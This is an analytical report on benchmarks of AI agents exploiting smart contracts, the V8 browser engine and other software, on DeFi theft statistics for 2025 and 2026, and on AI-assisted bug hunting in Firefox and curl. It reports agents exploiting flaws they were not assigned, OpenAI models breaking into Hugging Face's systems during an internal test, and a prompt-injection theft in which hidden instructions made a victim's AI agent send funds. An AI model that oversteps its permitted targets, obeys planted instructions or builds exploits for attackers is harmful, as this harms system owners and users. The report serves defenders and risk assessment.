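Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, reached the opposite conclusion. On the original tasks, their best results were similar for detection (47.5%) and lower for exploitation (61.1%). But about 36 of the 40 projects in EVMbench had been public since before August 2025, so they collected 22 real thefts that happened after nearly every model they tested was released, and within days of the others' release. The best agent found the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases they could grade. Five agents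 then had six hours per case to write an exploit, and all 110 attempts failed. The agents spent most of their time reading code, gave up after failed transactions, or couldn't put the necessary steps together.

An agent with a true success rate of 13% could fail on all 22 cases by bad luck, but this would be extremely unlikely at the 65% that Opus 4.5 reached on SCONE-bench. Much of the gap is probably due to how much help the agents received. On SCONE-bench, each model had eight attempts, the contract's balances and a tool for selling tokens. Peng and colleagues made their agents collect this information and gather the tokens needed for the attack themselves. A criminal could write the missing tools once and reuse them for every contract, so the agents' failure on all 22 cases probably understates what a well-prepared attacker could have done with the same models.

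An AI agent's success rate in tests on past exploits can depend heavily on its access to the answers. *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, from the security research team at the venture capital firm a16z crypto, describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 20 price-manipulation attacks, in which a flash loan distorts the price that a lending contract relies on. The agent first produced a profitable exploit in 10 cases, but it had been able to look up the real attackers' transactions. When the team blocked access to these, the agent succeeded in two. The team then wrote guidance based on the same 20 attacks, with common patterns and templates for exploiting them, and the agent succeeded in 14.

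The 70% is the most that such guidance could achieve and doesn't predict how the agent would do on new contracts. In every failure, the agent still identified the flaw. In one case it checked each lending market separately and concluded that the attack would lose money, whereas the real attacker had borrowed repeatedly through two cooperating contracts and drained several markets. In another it chose the right strategy but underestimated the profit and gave up. The agent succeeded more often when a16z crypto lowered the required profit from $10,000 to $100, so it failed in some cases because it misjudged the profit, which better instructions might correct.

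Neither of these tests included Mythos Preview. Its 12 successes out of 12 suggest that it can carry out attacks that earlier models failed at, although it had all the help that SCONE-bench provides.

### Finding, exploiting and repairing the same contracts

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests detection, exploitation and repair separately, using 541 past attacks. In the detection task, the agent gets only an address and a block number and must name the type of flaw and the function that contains it. In the exploitation task, the agent is told the flaw type and function, and its score is its profit as a share of the real attacker's, averaged over 200 cases. The repair task uses 94 contracts with proxies, and a repair counts only if it stops the original attack and past legitimate transactions still work.

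GPT-5.5, using OpenAI's Codex software, scored 37.5% on detection, 43.7% on exploitation and 23.4% on repair. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 98.9% of the attacks, but only 1.1% of its repairs also kept the function working for legitimate users, because most made it unusable for everyone.

AI agents have done far better at repair in other tests. On EVMbench, GPT-5.2 repaired 90.2% of the flaws when told which mechanism was broken. For conventional software, Stanford CRFM reported repair rates of up to 90% on BountyBench in May 2025, with much older models. Contracts may be harder to repair, but the stricter check is a more likely reason for the gap. A vendor that lets AI write its patches should therefore replay a large sample of its customers' normal activity before release, as Huang and colleagues did, rather than rely on a short list of tests.

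Scores fell on newer attacks. Opus 4.7's detection score fell from 36.3% for attacks before 2025 to 20.9% for later ones, while its exploitation score fell less, from 44.9% to 38.8%. Huang and colleagues treat all attacks from 2025 onwards as unknown to the models. But Xiao and colleagues put the older Opus 4.5's knowledge cutoff at June 2025, so newer models had probably seen some of these attacks. The fall on attacks they had not seen may therefore be larger.

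### The ladder from a crash to control of a browser engine

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested agents on 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Each agent received the source code and the patch, and had 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one tool call. V8's normal defences stayed on. The table covers three of the models and shows the number of flaws on which each one reached a given step in at least one of three runs.

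| Step | What the agent must do | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the flaw | Make V8 run the code that the patch changed | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Trigger it | Make the vulnerable version fail in a way that the repaired one doesn't | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gain abilities inside the sandbox | For example, read or alter chosen data there | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Gain abilities outside it | For example, read or alter memory anywhere in the process | 21 | 2 | 0 |
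| Redirect the program | Make V8 jump to an address that the researchers choose | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Run code | Make V8 carry out the attacker's own instructions | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A program grades each exploit, so an agent can't pass by claiming success. For instance, to test whether an exploit can read memory outside the sandbox, the program hides a random number there and checks whether the exploit returns it. The program repeats the test with different memory layouts to rule out exploits that work only by luck.

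The usual figure for Mythos Preview is 21 of 41 flaws. It combines the 18 in the table with those from a second round, in which the test software sometimes prompted the model to continue or finish. GPT-5.5 used one flaw to run its own code when working through Codex, and two according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. No other model did this.

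Most of the models got no further than the sandbox, and many stopped before using all their turns, so more turns would not have helped them much. For one flaw, Mythos Preview built an exploit that worked almost every time, while the publicly known exploits were unreliable. Lee had once discussed the same plan with someone who had written one of the public exploits, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

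The 41 flaws date from 2024 or later and are public, so memory may have helped here as it did with old contracts.

### A broader test, with defences off and on

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers much more software. It contains 898 flaws, of which 520 are in ordinary programs and libraries such as FFmpeg and OpenSSL, 185 are in V8 and 193 are in the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but no patch. It has two hours to run unauthorized code and use it to read a secret file. A second AI model then checks whether the agent used the intended flaw.

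With standard defences off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17% of the total) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). A perfect score was impossible because some of the flaws can't lead to this kind of attack. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the researchers estimated that 60–70% of the tasks were exploitable, so Mythos Preview succeeded on roughly a quarter of those. It was still solving new tasks when the researchers extended the time limit to six hours.

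The researchers then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. These defences include placing code and data at random addresses, so that an attacker can't predict where they are. Owners of old or rarely updated software can often turn them on without waiting for a patch, though some attacks will still succeed.

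Wang and colleagues also saw agents give up early, as a16z crypto had in DeFi. Opus 4.7 often decided that a flaw was unexploitable and stopped, so it succeeded on only seven tasks, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6. Other agents found and exploited flaws they had not been given, even though the test was of exploitation. Mythos Preview reached the secret file another 69 times this way.

The researchers had special permission to run most of the models without their usual safety filters. When they switched OpenAI's filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any task. The scores therefore measure what a model can do without these filters, which may be much more than a criminal can get from the ordinary service. The ability also extends beyond test programs. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during an internal ExploitGym test, OpenAI models broke into the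 systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, updated on November 25, 2026, tests agents on the kind of target least like a smart contract. The agents attack 100 private copies of web services without seeing the source code, and must find the flaw and complete four steps in a row. The best model, Claude Opus 5, solved 22. The only other Anthropic model listed is the small Claude Haiku 5.5, so the strongest models might do better. Even so, the result fits the expectation that hosted services with hidden code would be among the last targets that automated attacks could exploit.

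### Whether contract skill came first

Six models took both CyberChainBench and ExploitGym. In both tests the researchers identified the flaw and the agent had to build the exploit, so the comparison is fairer than one with SCONE-bench.

| Model | Contracts: average share of the real attacker's profit | ExploitGym successes, defences off | ExploitGym successes, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.7% | 120 | 21 |
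| GPT-5.4 | 43.3% | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.3% | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.4% | 15 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.9% | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.2% | 12 | 0 |

Four of the six models could exploit contracts but failed to exploit conventional software with its defences on. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.4 on contracts but produced more than twice as many conventional exploits. We would expect both patterns if models became able to exploit contracts before conventional software.

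Release dates also suggest that AI models could exploit contracts about four and a half months before they could exploit a well-defended browser engine. Opus 4.5, released on November 24, 2025, exploited 65% of the contracts that were new to it. Cheng and colleagues write that the strongest models of February 2026 could barely develop exploits for conventional software, even with most defences off. Mythos Preview, which exploited about half of the V8 flaws, reached Anthropic's partners on April 7. The gap was longer for publicly available models, since those that Lee and Brumley tested in May still failed on nearly every V8 flaw.

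AI agents became able to exploit smart contracts and ordinary web software at about the same time. In BountyBench, published in May 2025, agents that were told about a flaw could exploit it in 32.5% to 67.5% of cases. A1 had similar success in tests on contracts at around that time. How soon agents could exploit a target seems to depend on how well defended it is and how much of its code they can see. Contracts are among the easier targets on both counts, as are typical open-source web applications.

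A high score on contracts is also a poor guide to how well a particular model exploits conventional software. Opus 4.7 did almost as well as GPT-5.5 on contracts but had one seventeenth as many successes on ExploitGym, so a browser maker who compared only their contract scores would have thought them about equally dangerous.

The lead that contracts had over browsers may not be the same length next time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 security tests into one index and finds that Mythos Preview arrived about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. A single release can therefore jump ahead by more than that entire lead.

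The index can't show which skill came first, because it combines SCONE-bench and the conventional tests into one score. It also appears to compare Mythos Preview's 100% on the 12 new contracts with older models' results on the original 405, which would exaggerate the jump. However, scores on other tests in the index rose sharply too. Epoch AI also says that earlier models were already good at finding flaws in conventional software, and that Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in exploiting them. If so, any lead models had in attacking contracts was in exploiting flaws rather than finding them.

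Browser and kernel developers now have little reason to rely on smart contract results as a warning. Lee and Brumley's 123 basic runs with Mythos Preview cost about $25,000, or $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws the model fully exploited. A large vendor can afford to run such a test on its own recent patches whenever a stronger model appears. Contract results are more useful to makers of products that no public test covers, but ExploitGym's results for ordinary programs would usually match those products more closely. Wang and colleagues did not test Windows, iOS or Android.

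### What the dollar totals measure

Among 48 contracts exploited since the start of 2025, Xiao and colleagues found almost no correlation between the complexity of a contract's code and the revenue from exploiting it. Revenue depended mainly on how much the contract held when it was attacked. The calculator flaw was worth nearly eight times as much in June as in October, although exploiting it took no more skill.

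Huang and colleagues' results show how misleading the totals can be when they are used to compare models:

| Model | Average share of the real attacker's profit | Total taken from 200 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.7% | $57.4 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.3% | $45.5 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.6% | $44.7 million |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.9% | $35.0 million |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.3% | $25.3 million |

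GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 have nearly the same average, but GPT-5.5 took more than twice as much money. GLM-5.1 was much less successful than GPT-5.4 and still took $10 million more. This is most likely because a few of the 200 contracts held far more money than the rest. In the full set of 541 attacks, the median profit was $49,000 and the largest was $513 million. A chart of revenue alone would make GPT-5.5 look more than twice as capable as GPT-5.4.

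Skill does affect the totals, as the threefold gap between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on the FPC contract shows. But the amounts held by different contracts can differ ten-thousandfold.

The $4.6 million is a lower bound on the harm AI could do, as Xiao and colleagues claim, only if a thief could have found the vulnerable contracts among thousands and reached them before the real attacker did. The researchers pointed the agents to contracts they knew were vulnerable, on a copy of the blockchain where nobody else was competing for the money. In the only experiment where the agents had to search for themselves, they took $3,694 and made a profit of $218.

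Even with the condition met, a lower bound of $35 million doesn't help a bank or a hospital decide how much to spend. For example, Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each V8 flaw in Lee and Brumley's test. At that price, Mythos Preview's 18 exploits would be worth at most $180,000, about half a percent of what it took from 12 contracts. Yet far fewer models could have written the browser exploits than the contract exploits.

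The share of new cases that a model exploits and the cost per success are together a better measure than revenue of how quickly attackers are improving. Researchers who report revenue could make it more useful by also giving the median and the total without the two largest contracts. Dollar amounts matter to owners of a DeFi service for a different reason, because a thief who can exploit either of two contracts will probably start with the one that holds more money.

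## Recorded DeFi losses in 2025 and 2026

If AI agents can empty contracts as easily in practice as in experiments, thefts from contracts should have become more frequent, larger or both. In the first half of 2026, these thefts were more frequent than a year earlier but brought in less money. Three of the year's largest crypto thefts, from Binance, KelpDAO and Drift, began with attacks on people and servers rather than flaws in contract code.

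### What each source counts

Nobody keeps an official register of crypto thefts, so security firms and data sites each compile a list by their own rules. CertiK's *Hack3D* (2026) covers hacks, phishing and scams against exchanges and individuals as well as DeFi. Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026) has a similar scope but lists far fewer incidents. The data site DefiLlama (2026) lists hacks across crypto and gives a separate total for DeFi.

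The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026) reports figures from Immunefi, which runs bounty programmes for crypto projects. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) reports figures from QuillAudits, and Unchained's *Crypto Lost $1.1 Billion Across 212 Exploits in H1 2026* (2026) reports figures from the security firm Blockaid.

| List | What it covers | Incidents, first half of 2026 | Amount lost |
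|---|---|---|---|
| CertiK | Hacks, phishing and scams | 344 | $1.32 billion |
| Blockaid | Exploits, including those that use stolen keys | 212 | $1.1 billion |
| Immunefi | Hacks of crypto projects | 207 | $972 million |
| DefiLlama | Hacks across crypto, to early July | More than 140 | More than $1 billion |
| Hacken | Hacks and phishing | 111 | $1.25 billion |
| QuillAudits | DeFi hacks only | 87 | $935 million |

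The highest count of thefts is four times the lowest, but the highest total loss is only about 40% above the lowest. A few huge thefts account for most of the losses on every list, and the lists differ mainly in which small thefts they include. DefiLlama, for example, includes a 70-cent theft from a service called Coffer.

Better coverage can look like an increase in attacks. According to Unchained, Blockaid verified about 3.4 times as many exploits in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025, which implies about 62 for 2025. But *Crypto lost to hacks and scams in H1 2025 tops 2024 total* (Batycka, 2025) reports that CertiK counted 114 attacks on flawed code in the first half of 2025 alone. Blockaid's list for 2025 must have left out many attacks, so its growth rate doesn't show how fast attacks increased.

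### The series through November 2026

The longest comparable series come from CertiK's *Security Dashboard* (2026) and Hacken's quarterly totals. Only CertiK subtracts frozen or returned funds from its loss totals.

| Period | CertiK: incidents | CertiK: net losses | Hacken: total losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 250 | $1.80 billion | $2.06 billion |
| Second quarter | 177 | $921 million | $1.03 billion |
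| Third quarter | 180 | $582 million | $511 million |
| Fourth quarter | 192 | $553 million | $399 million |
| 2026, first quarter | 186 | $601 million | $483 million |
| Second quarter | 223 | $724 million | $764 million |
| Third quarter | 255 | $879 million | $1.18 billion |
| October | 96 | $3.72 billion | |
| November 1–21 | 48 | $213 million | |

Both firms' incident counts rose in the second and third quarters of 2026. Hacken's went from 44 in the first quarter to 67 in the second and, according to its website, 107 in the third. Immunefi's count for the first half of the year and DefiLlama's 99 hacks in the second quarter were both records, but CertiK's 255 incidents in the third quarter only matched its count for the last quarter of 2024.

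CertiK's broader scope, which includes phishing, explains part of the difference. CertiK recorded 345 incidents in the first half of 2025 and 344 in the first half of 2026, but phishing fell from 132 incidents to 63 while attacks on code rose.

Recent figures may still rise. CertiK's dashboard now shows 409 incidents for the first half of 2026, 65 more than in its report on that period. CertiK may have learned of more thefts since publishing the report, or the dashboard may cover more kinds of incident.

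Most of October's losses came from the Binance theft. CertiK classifies 97% of that month's losses as "exploit", a label readers could easily take to mean flawed code. DefiLlama attributes the theft to Binance's operational infrastructure, which the attackers may have reached through an engineer's laptop. Between October 27 and November 28, DefiLlama's total for 2026 rose from $2.37 billion to $8.84 billion, while its all-time total for DeFi rose by only $61 million, less than 1% as much.

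November was closer to an ordinary month. DefiLlama recorded about $101 million in losses for the month up to November 27, while CertiK counted $268.2 million for the whole month. Four thefts account for three-quarters of DefiLlama's total: an intrusion at the exchange Mercado Bitcoin, and leaked or compromised keys at Wagyu, Chainflip and Lighter. Based on a manual sort of the entries' descriptions, flaws in the code of DeFi services caused about $13 million in losses, or one-eighth of DefiLlama's total.

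One of the smallest entries that month could matter most to conventional defenders. On November 16 an attacker inserted malicious code into scripts that the software company Optimizely supplies to 178 organisations, including HSBC, the BBC and Zoom. The code also tried to steal payment card details and attack visitors' iPhones. DefiLlama records a loss of $2,260, the cryptocurrency that victims probably sent to the attacker's addresses. This figure covers only crypto losses, so it leaves out the main damage from an attack like this.

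### Two thefts in April

Drift, a trading service on the Solana blockchain, lost $285 million on April 1, 2026. According to Hacken, attackers linked to North Korea spent six months deceiving the team whose signatures authorised sensitive changes. The attackers obtained signed approvals that Solana allowed them to submit later. They then created a fake token, used it to inflate a price that Drift relied on, and emptied the vaults in about 12 minutes. Drift had no timelock, so the team had no chance to cancel the approvals.

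The second theft, on April 18, targeted KelpDAO's bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains. The bridge relied on a single verifier to approve releases of KelpDAO's rsETH tokens. Attackers, whom Hacken also links to North Korea, corrupted the data this verifier received, and the bridge released about 116,500 unbacked rsETH. Hacken puts the theft at $292 million. The attackers used the tokens as collateral for loans from the lending service Aave and left it with about $177 million in bad debt. As the damage spread, assets held at the largest DeFi lending platform fell by nearly $9 billion, PYMNTS reports.

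These two thefts make up 75.5% of Hacken's total for the second quarter. Total losses rose 58% from the first quarter, but they fell by about 7% if these two thefts and a $282 million phishing theft in the first quarter are excluded. Hacken at first counted the Drift theft in the first quarter because of its size, although it happened a day after the quarter ended. On that basis, losses would have fallen by 38% in the second quarter.

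CertiK's comparison of the two half-years has a similar problem. Its finding that losses rose 28% excludes the $1.45 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in 2025 but excludes nothing from 2026. CertiK's *Crypto Losses Surpass $2.47 Billion in H1 2025* (2025) gives $690 million for the first half of 2025 without the two largest thefts. Without the Drift and KelpDAO losses, the 2026 figure is about $740 million, only 7% higher.

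Hacken attributes 88.3% of the second quarter's losses to compromised keys, signers and infrastructure, while DefiLlama attributes 45% to keys and access control. Most of the difference probably comes from KelpDAO, which DefiLlama classifies as a bridge exploit. Hacken judges that a conventional code audit would not have caught the KelpDAO or Drift attacks. Both thefts used methods that also work against companies with no smart contracts. A bank can learn more from them about protecting its staff and payment approvals than about how many flaws AI can find in its code.

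### More contract thefts, for less money

For attacks on contract code alone, CertiK's figures show a sharp change:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on code | 114 | 204 |
| Losses | $283 million | $152 million |
| Average loss | $2.5 million | $743,000 |

The number of attacks on code rose by 79%, but the 2025 figure may be too low. Batycka gives a total of 290 incidents of all kinds for that half of 2025, and CertiK now gives 345. If all 55 extra incidents were attacks on code, the rise would be 21%.

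Hacken's figures for 2026 follow the same pattern. Contract exploits rose from 28 in the first quarter (BeInCrypto, *Hacken's Q1 2026 Report Shows Where Web3 Security is Still Lacking*, 2026) to 44 in the second, while losses rose only slightly, from $86.2 million to $87.7 million.

Sources disagree about how the median loss has changed, though it should be more informative than the average because one large theft can't distort it. Immunefi reports that the median loss per DeFi exploit has fallen 75% since 2022. CertiK's median for all incidents fell by about 36% in 2025, to $104,000, according to CoinMarketCap's *Crypto Hacks Hit $3.3B Despite 162 Fewer Incidents, Certik Reports*. It then rose by a third, to $138,703, in the first half of 2026. CertiK's figure includes phishing and scams, so the drop in phishing incidents could have changed it even if contract thefts stayed the same size.

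Cheap automated scanning should produce many small thefts. In Gervais and Zhou's simple model, an attacker can break even on exploits worth as little as $6,000. Of the 15 or so contract thefts with a stated sum in DefiLlama's November list, only two were for $20,000 or less. This is some evidence against widespread scanning for small sums, although victims and researchers are most likely to miss the smallest thefts.

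Limits on withdrawals reduced the damage in two recent cases. At Arcus Perps, an attacker inflated an account balance and withdrew $2.23 million in November, but a bridge's rate limit blocked requests for another $3 million. At Sovryn, a 24-hour withdrawal delay let the team stop seven withdrawals after an attacker had taken about $914,000. Neither limit depended on knowing about the flaw beforehand, so a payment company might want similar limits on its own transfers.

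### Why thieves are returning to old contracts

CertiK reports that contracts more than a year old made up a growing share of those attacked in the first half of 2026. It counted 73 attacks on code at least a year old in those six months, compared with 45 in all of 2025. If these attacks had grown only as fast as CertiK's count of all attacks on code, there would have been about 40 in the first half of 2026.

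The increase fits the idea that AI has made it cheap to search neglected code. Gabi Urrutia makes this case in DL News' *Crypto hackers armed with AI stand to make millions of dollars* and names the theft from Truebit's old contract as a likely example, though Urrutia's security firm, Halborn, sells protection against such attacks. Language models can find old flaws. Hacken notes that somebody used one to identify a four-year-old flaw in the cryptocurrency Zcash.

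But the rise could have other causes. The supply of old contracts grows every year, and some still hold money. Developers may also have made new contracts harder to attack, which would push thieves towards older ones. Copied code also makes incidents harder to count. In November attackers exploited one missing check to rob 77 vaults run by ACryptoS on five blockchains. DefiLlama lists this as one incident, but a firm that counted each blockchain separately would list five.

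Hacken also offers an explanation that doesn't depend on new tools. When a project releases a new version, its audits, monitoring and bounties usually move to that version, but anyone can still call the old contracts directly. Raydium had disabled deposits to its old contracts through its website, but the contracts still accepted them, and Raydium lost $1.34 million. Thetanuts lost $2.1 million from an old vault whose logic nobody had reviewed since its original audit.

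To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need the number of attacks per old contract that still holds money, counting copies of the same flaw once. If that rate rose while protection stayed the same, better search tools would be the most likely cause. Owners can remove old contracts' permissions without knowing the cause. Troves lost about 8.6 bitcoin in October because a contract it had replaced still had permission to move funds. A company takes the same risk when it replaces a server but leaves the old one running with its passwords still valid.

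### Why AI use is hard to prove

Hacken found no exploit in the second quarter of 2026 that forensic evidence tied to AI, and it calls the link between model releases and the number of incidents speculative. In one case that quarter, a thief used hidden instructions to make an AI agent send about $174,000, but the victim, not the thief, was using the agent.

Theft from a smart contract leaves a public transaction and often the compiled code of the attacker's contract. A person and a model could write the same code, and the transaction wouldn't show which of them did. Investigators of conventional attacks sometimes recover more, as Google did when it found exploit_agent on a criminal's server. Someone stealing from a smart contract doesn't have to leave tools on the victim's machines.

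The available evidence of AI use comes from attackers' behaviour. Stephen Ajayi of Hacken told DL News that attackers were testing thousands of contracts within minutes and making identical attempts against many at once. He said this was consistent with AI-driven automation, but also with ordinary scripts. A script can repeat an attack that a person designed, so speed alone can't show whether a person or an AI found the flaw.

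AI could also increase thefts by writing faulty contracts. Hacken thinks AI-generated code is probably common in DeFi, but says no reliable figure exists because developers edit the code and rarely record where it came from. A rise in thefts from new contracts might reflect careless use of AI by developers, better attacks using AI, or both. These causes call for different defences, because a team can review its own code before release but can't control what attackers use.

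One test for AI-assisted theft would be to run older search tools and current AI models on the contracts exploited each month, as they stood before the theft. If the share of flaws that only the newest models could find rose soon after those models appeared, the case for AI assistance would be much stronger, though this result would not prove that AI was used in any particular theft.

### Losses compared with the money at risk

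Thefts can fall because security has improved or because there is less to steal. According to PYMNTS, the money in DeFi fell by more than $20 billion between the start of 2026 and late May, partly because crypto prices fell. DefiLlama put the total at about $74 billion in early July, which suggests a fall of roughly a fifth. Hacken recorded almost the same losses from contract flaws in the second quarter as in the first, so the risk to each remaining dollar probably rose.

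Dividing losses by deposits also removes much of the effect of crypto prices. If ether loses half its value, the dollar value of a 1,000-ether theft halves, but so does the dollar value of the ether on deposit.

According to Hacken, DeFi lost $751 million in the second quarter, about 1% of the $74 billion it held. Excluding Drift and KelpDAO, the share was 0.23%, and losses from contract flaws alone were 0.12%. DefiLlama's all-time total for DeFi thefts rose by $227 million, from $9.118 billion in late August to $9.345 billion on November 28. That increase is about 0.27% of the $84 billion DeFi held at the end of October, though some of it may be older thefts that DefiLlama added late.

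These rates are averages, and the risk varies greatly between services. A useful rate for old contracts would have to divide the losses from those contracts by the money held in them.

### Three claims about an AI crime wave

Manuel Araoz declared all of DeFi unsafe in May. He runs OpenZeppelin, which audits contracts and gains customers when projects worry about flaws. Taken literally, his claim is too strong for the losses so far. At the rate of the three months to late November, a depositor with an average share of the risk would lose about 1% a year, which is high for savings but far from certain ruin. He reasoned that defenders must fix every bug, but thieves took most of the money lost in the second quarter without needing a bug in a contract. Still, he was warning about what attackers could do, and a few months of low losses can't rule out a flaw in a service that holds billions.

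Mitchell Amador, the head of Immunefi, blamed new AI models for the attacks. Immunefi depends on projects that pay for bounties, and its report credits bounties, among other measures, for the fall in DeFi losses since 2022. The rise in attacks on code and the smaller average theft support Amador's claim, but the timing is weaker evidence. CertiK's monthly count jumped from 52 in February to 78 in March, before Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to its partners on April 7. The count then stayed between 72 and 78 until July and reached 96 in September and October. Earlier models could have contributed to the first jump, and criminals may have needed months to adopt newer ones. But if the delay is left unspecified, almost any rise would fit the claim, so Amador would need to say which models mattered and how soon attacks should follow.

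Haseeb Qureshi, a managing partner at the investment firm Dragonfly, called the feared wave a false alarm. Dragonfly invests in crypto companies, which benefit when people trust DeFi. Immunefi's figures give him some support. They put DeFi exploit losses at $680.3 million, 74% below the 2022 peak of $2.62 billion. A later report by The Block indicates that the $680.3 million covers only part of 2026. If it covers six months and the peak covers a full year, a full year of losses at the same pace would be about 48% below the peak.

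Qureshi's claim fits the amounts stolen better than the number of attacks. Thieves took less from flawed contracts in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but they attacked more often. Hacken lists smart contracts among the main causes of the $1.18 billion in losses it recorded for the third quarter. For a maker of old routers or office software, the number of successful attacks may matter more than the amounts stolen, since an attacker who can break into many small targets doesn't need any one of them to be very valuable.

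## Recorded flaws and attacks in conventional software in 2025 and 2026

Conventional software has no public ledger of thefts, so researchers have to rely on separate counts of flaws found, flaws fixed, flaws exploited and harm done. One count can rise without the others, because maintainers may never fix a flaw that a model finds, and attackers may never use it. In 2026 the numbers of flaws found and fixed rose steeply, mainly because defenders searched with AI. Far fewer attacks are known to have involved an AI-built exploit, and nobody has a reliable total for the harm.

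### Firefox: from 22 vulnerabilities to 271

In early 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4.6 search the code of Firefox, Mozilla's browser. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) recount in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that the model reported its first flaw after 20 minutes. While the researchers were checking that flaw, the model found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. In two weeks it scanned nearly 6,000 files, and the team sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities and rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it had fixed in all of 2025. The 20% acceptance rate understates the model's accuracy, since Mozilla had asked the team to send everything without checking each crash.

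Mozilla then built its own search system, which it describes in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Mozilla uses the system to point a model at one file, tell it that the code contains a bug, and have it write and run tests until one makes the browser fail. The system discards any suspected bug that the model can't reproduce. Mozilla credits Claude Mythos Preview with finding 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150, and rated 180 of them high-severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

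Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Three of the figures below are approximate because Mozilla gives only a rough breakdown of 111 of those bugs into three groups.

| Who or what found the bug | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other AI models in the same system | About 37 |
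| Mozilla's other methods, such as fuzzing (feeding the browser malformed input) | About 37 |
| People outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mozilla's AI system therefore found about 82% of the bugs. The other 78 alone would have made April about three times as busy as a normal month in 2025. Some of the people outside Mozilla who reported bugs probably used AI too.

Mozilla changed the search method and the amount of effort as well as the model, so the jump from 22 to 271 doesn't measure how much better Mythos Preview is than Opus 4.6. Mozilla's new system had already found many unknown flaws with Opus 4.6.

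Mozilla rates a bug high when it causes a crash with dangerous symptoms, such as the use of memory that the program has already released. It doesn't usually build an exploit to check, so a high rating also doesn't mean that an attacker could take over a computer. Some of the bugs help only an attacker who already controls the sandboxed part of the browser. Others were simple mistakes that years of fuzzing had missed. In one, a web page could overflow a number that Firefox stored in 16 bits by adding more than 65,535 rows to a table.

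The model's failures are also useful to defenders. Outside researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by tampering with the templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla froze the templates instead of fixing each case, and later saw in its logs that the AI had tried this route many times without success. A vendor with too many reports to handle one by one can look for changes like this, which block a whole group of attacks.

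OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had not found, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026), and OpenAI sent Mozilla suggested fixes.

### One flaw in curl, and then many more

The program curl transfers data over the internet, and other software uses its code to do the same. More than 20 billion copies run in phones, cars, televisions and servers. In May 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a report from a Mythos Preview scan of curl's 176,000 lines of code, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), he writes that his team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The report also described, with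 few errors, about 20 bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities.

Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws than earlier tools. But those tools had already searched curl, leading to between 200 and 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, a dozen or more of them for published vulnerabilities. The scan tested what Mythos Preview could add after that work, whereas most projects have never had such a search.

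Curl still had other flaws. On August 24 Stenberg wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security could find nothing more. The security firm Aisle then ran its own AI system and sent 29 reports, which led to six vulnerabilities. This account comes from *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026), which Aisle published to promote its product. But Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) confirms the broader record, crediting the firm with 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or person has found in curl. One AI tool's failure to find flaws is therefore poor evidence that a program is safe.

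In November, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports that the team confirmed five, all of low severity, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. The patch proposed for the remaining one would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

| Search | Reports | Accepted as vulnerabilities |
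|---|---|---|
| Firefox, Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 112 | 22 (20%) |
| curl, Mythos Preview, May | 5 | 1 (20%) |
| curl, Aisle, August | 29 | 6 (21%) |
| curl, Anthropic's scanning service, November | 45 | 5 (11%) |

In three of these searches, maintainers had to read about five reports for each vulnerability, and in the fourth they had to read nine. Part of the drop in November occurred because the curl project had begun to require more before classifying a bug as a vulnerability.

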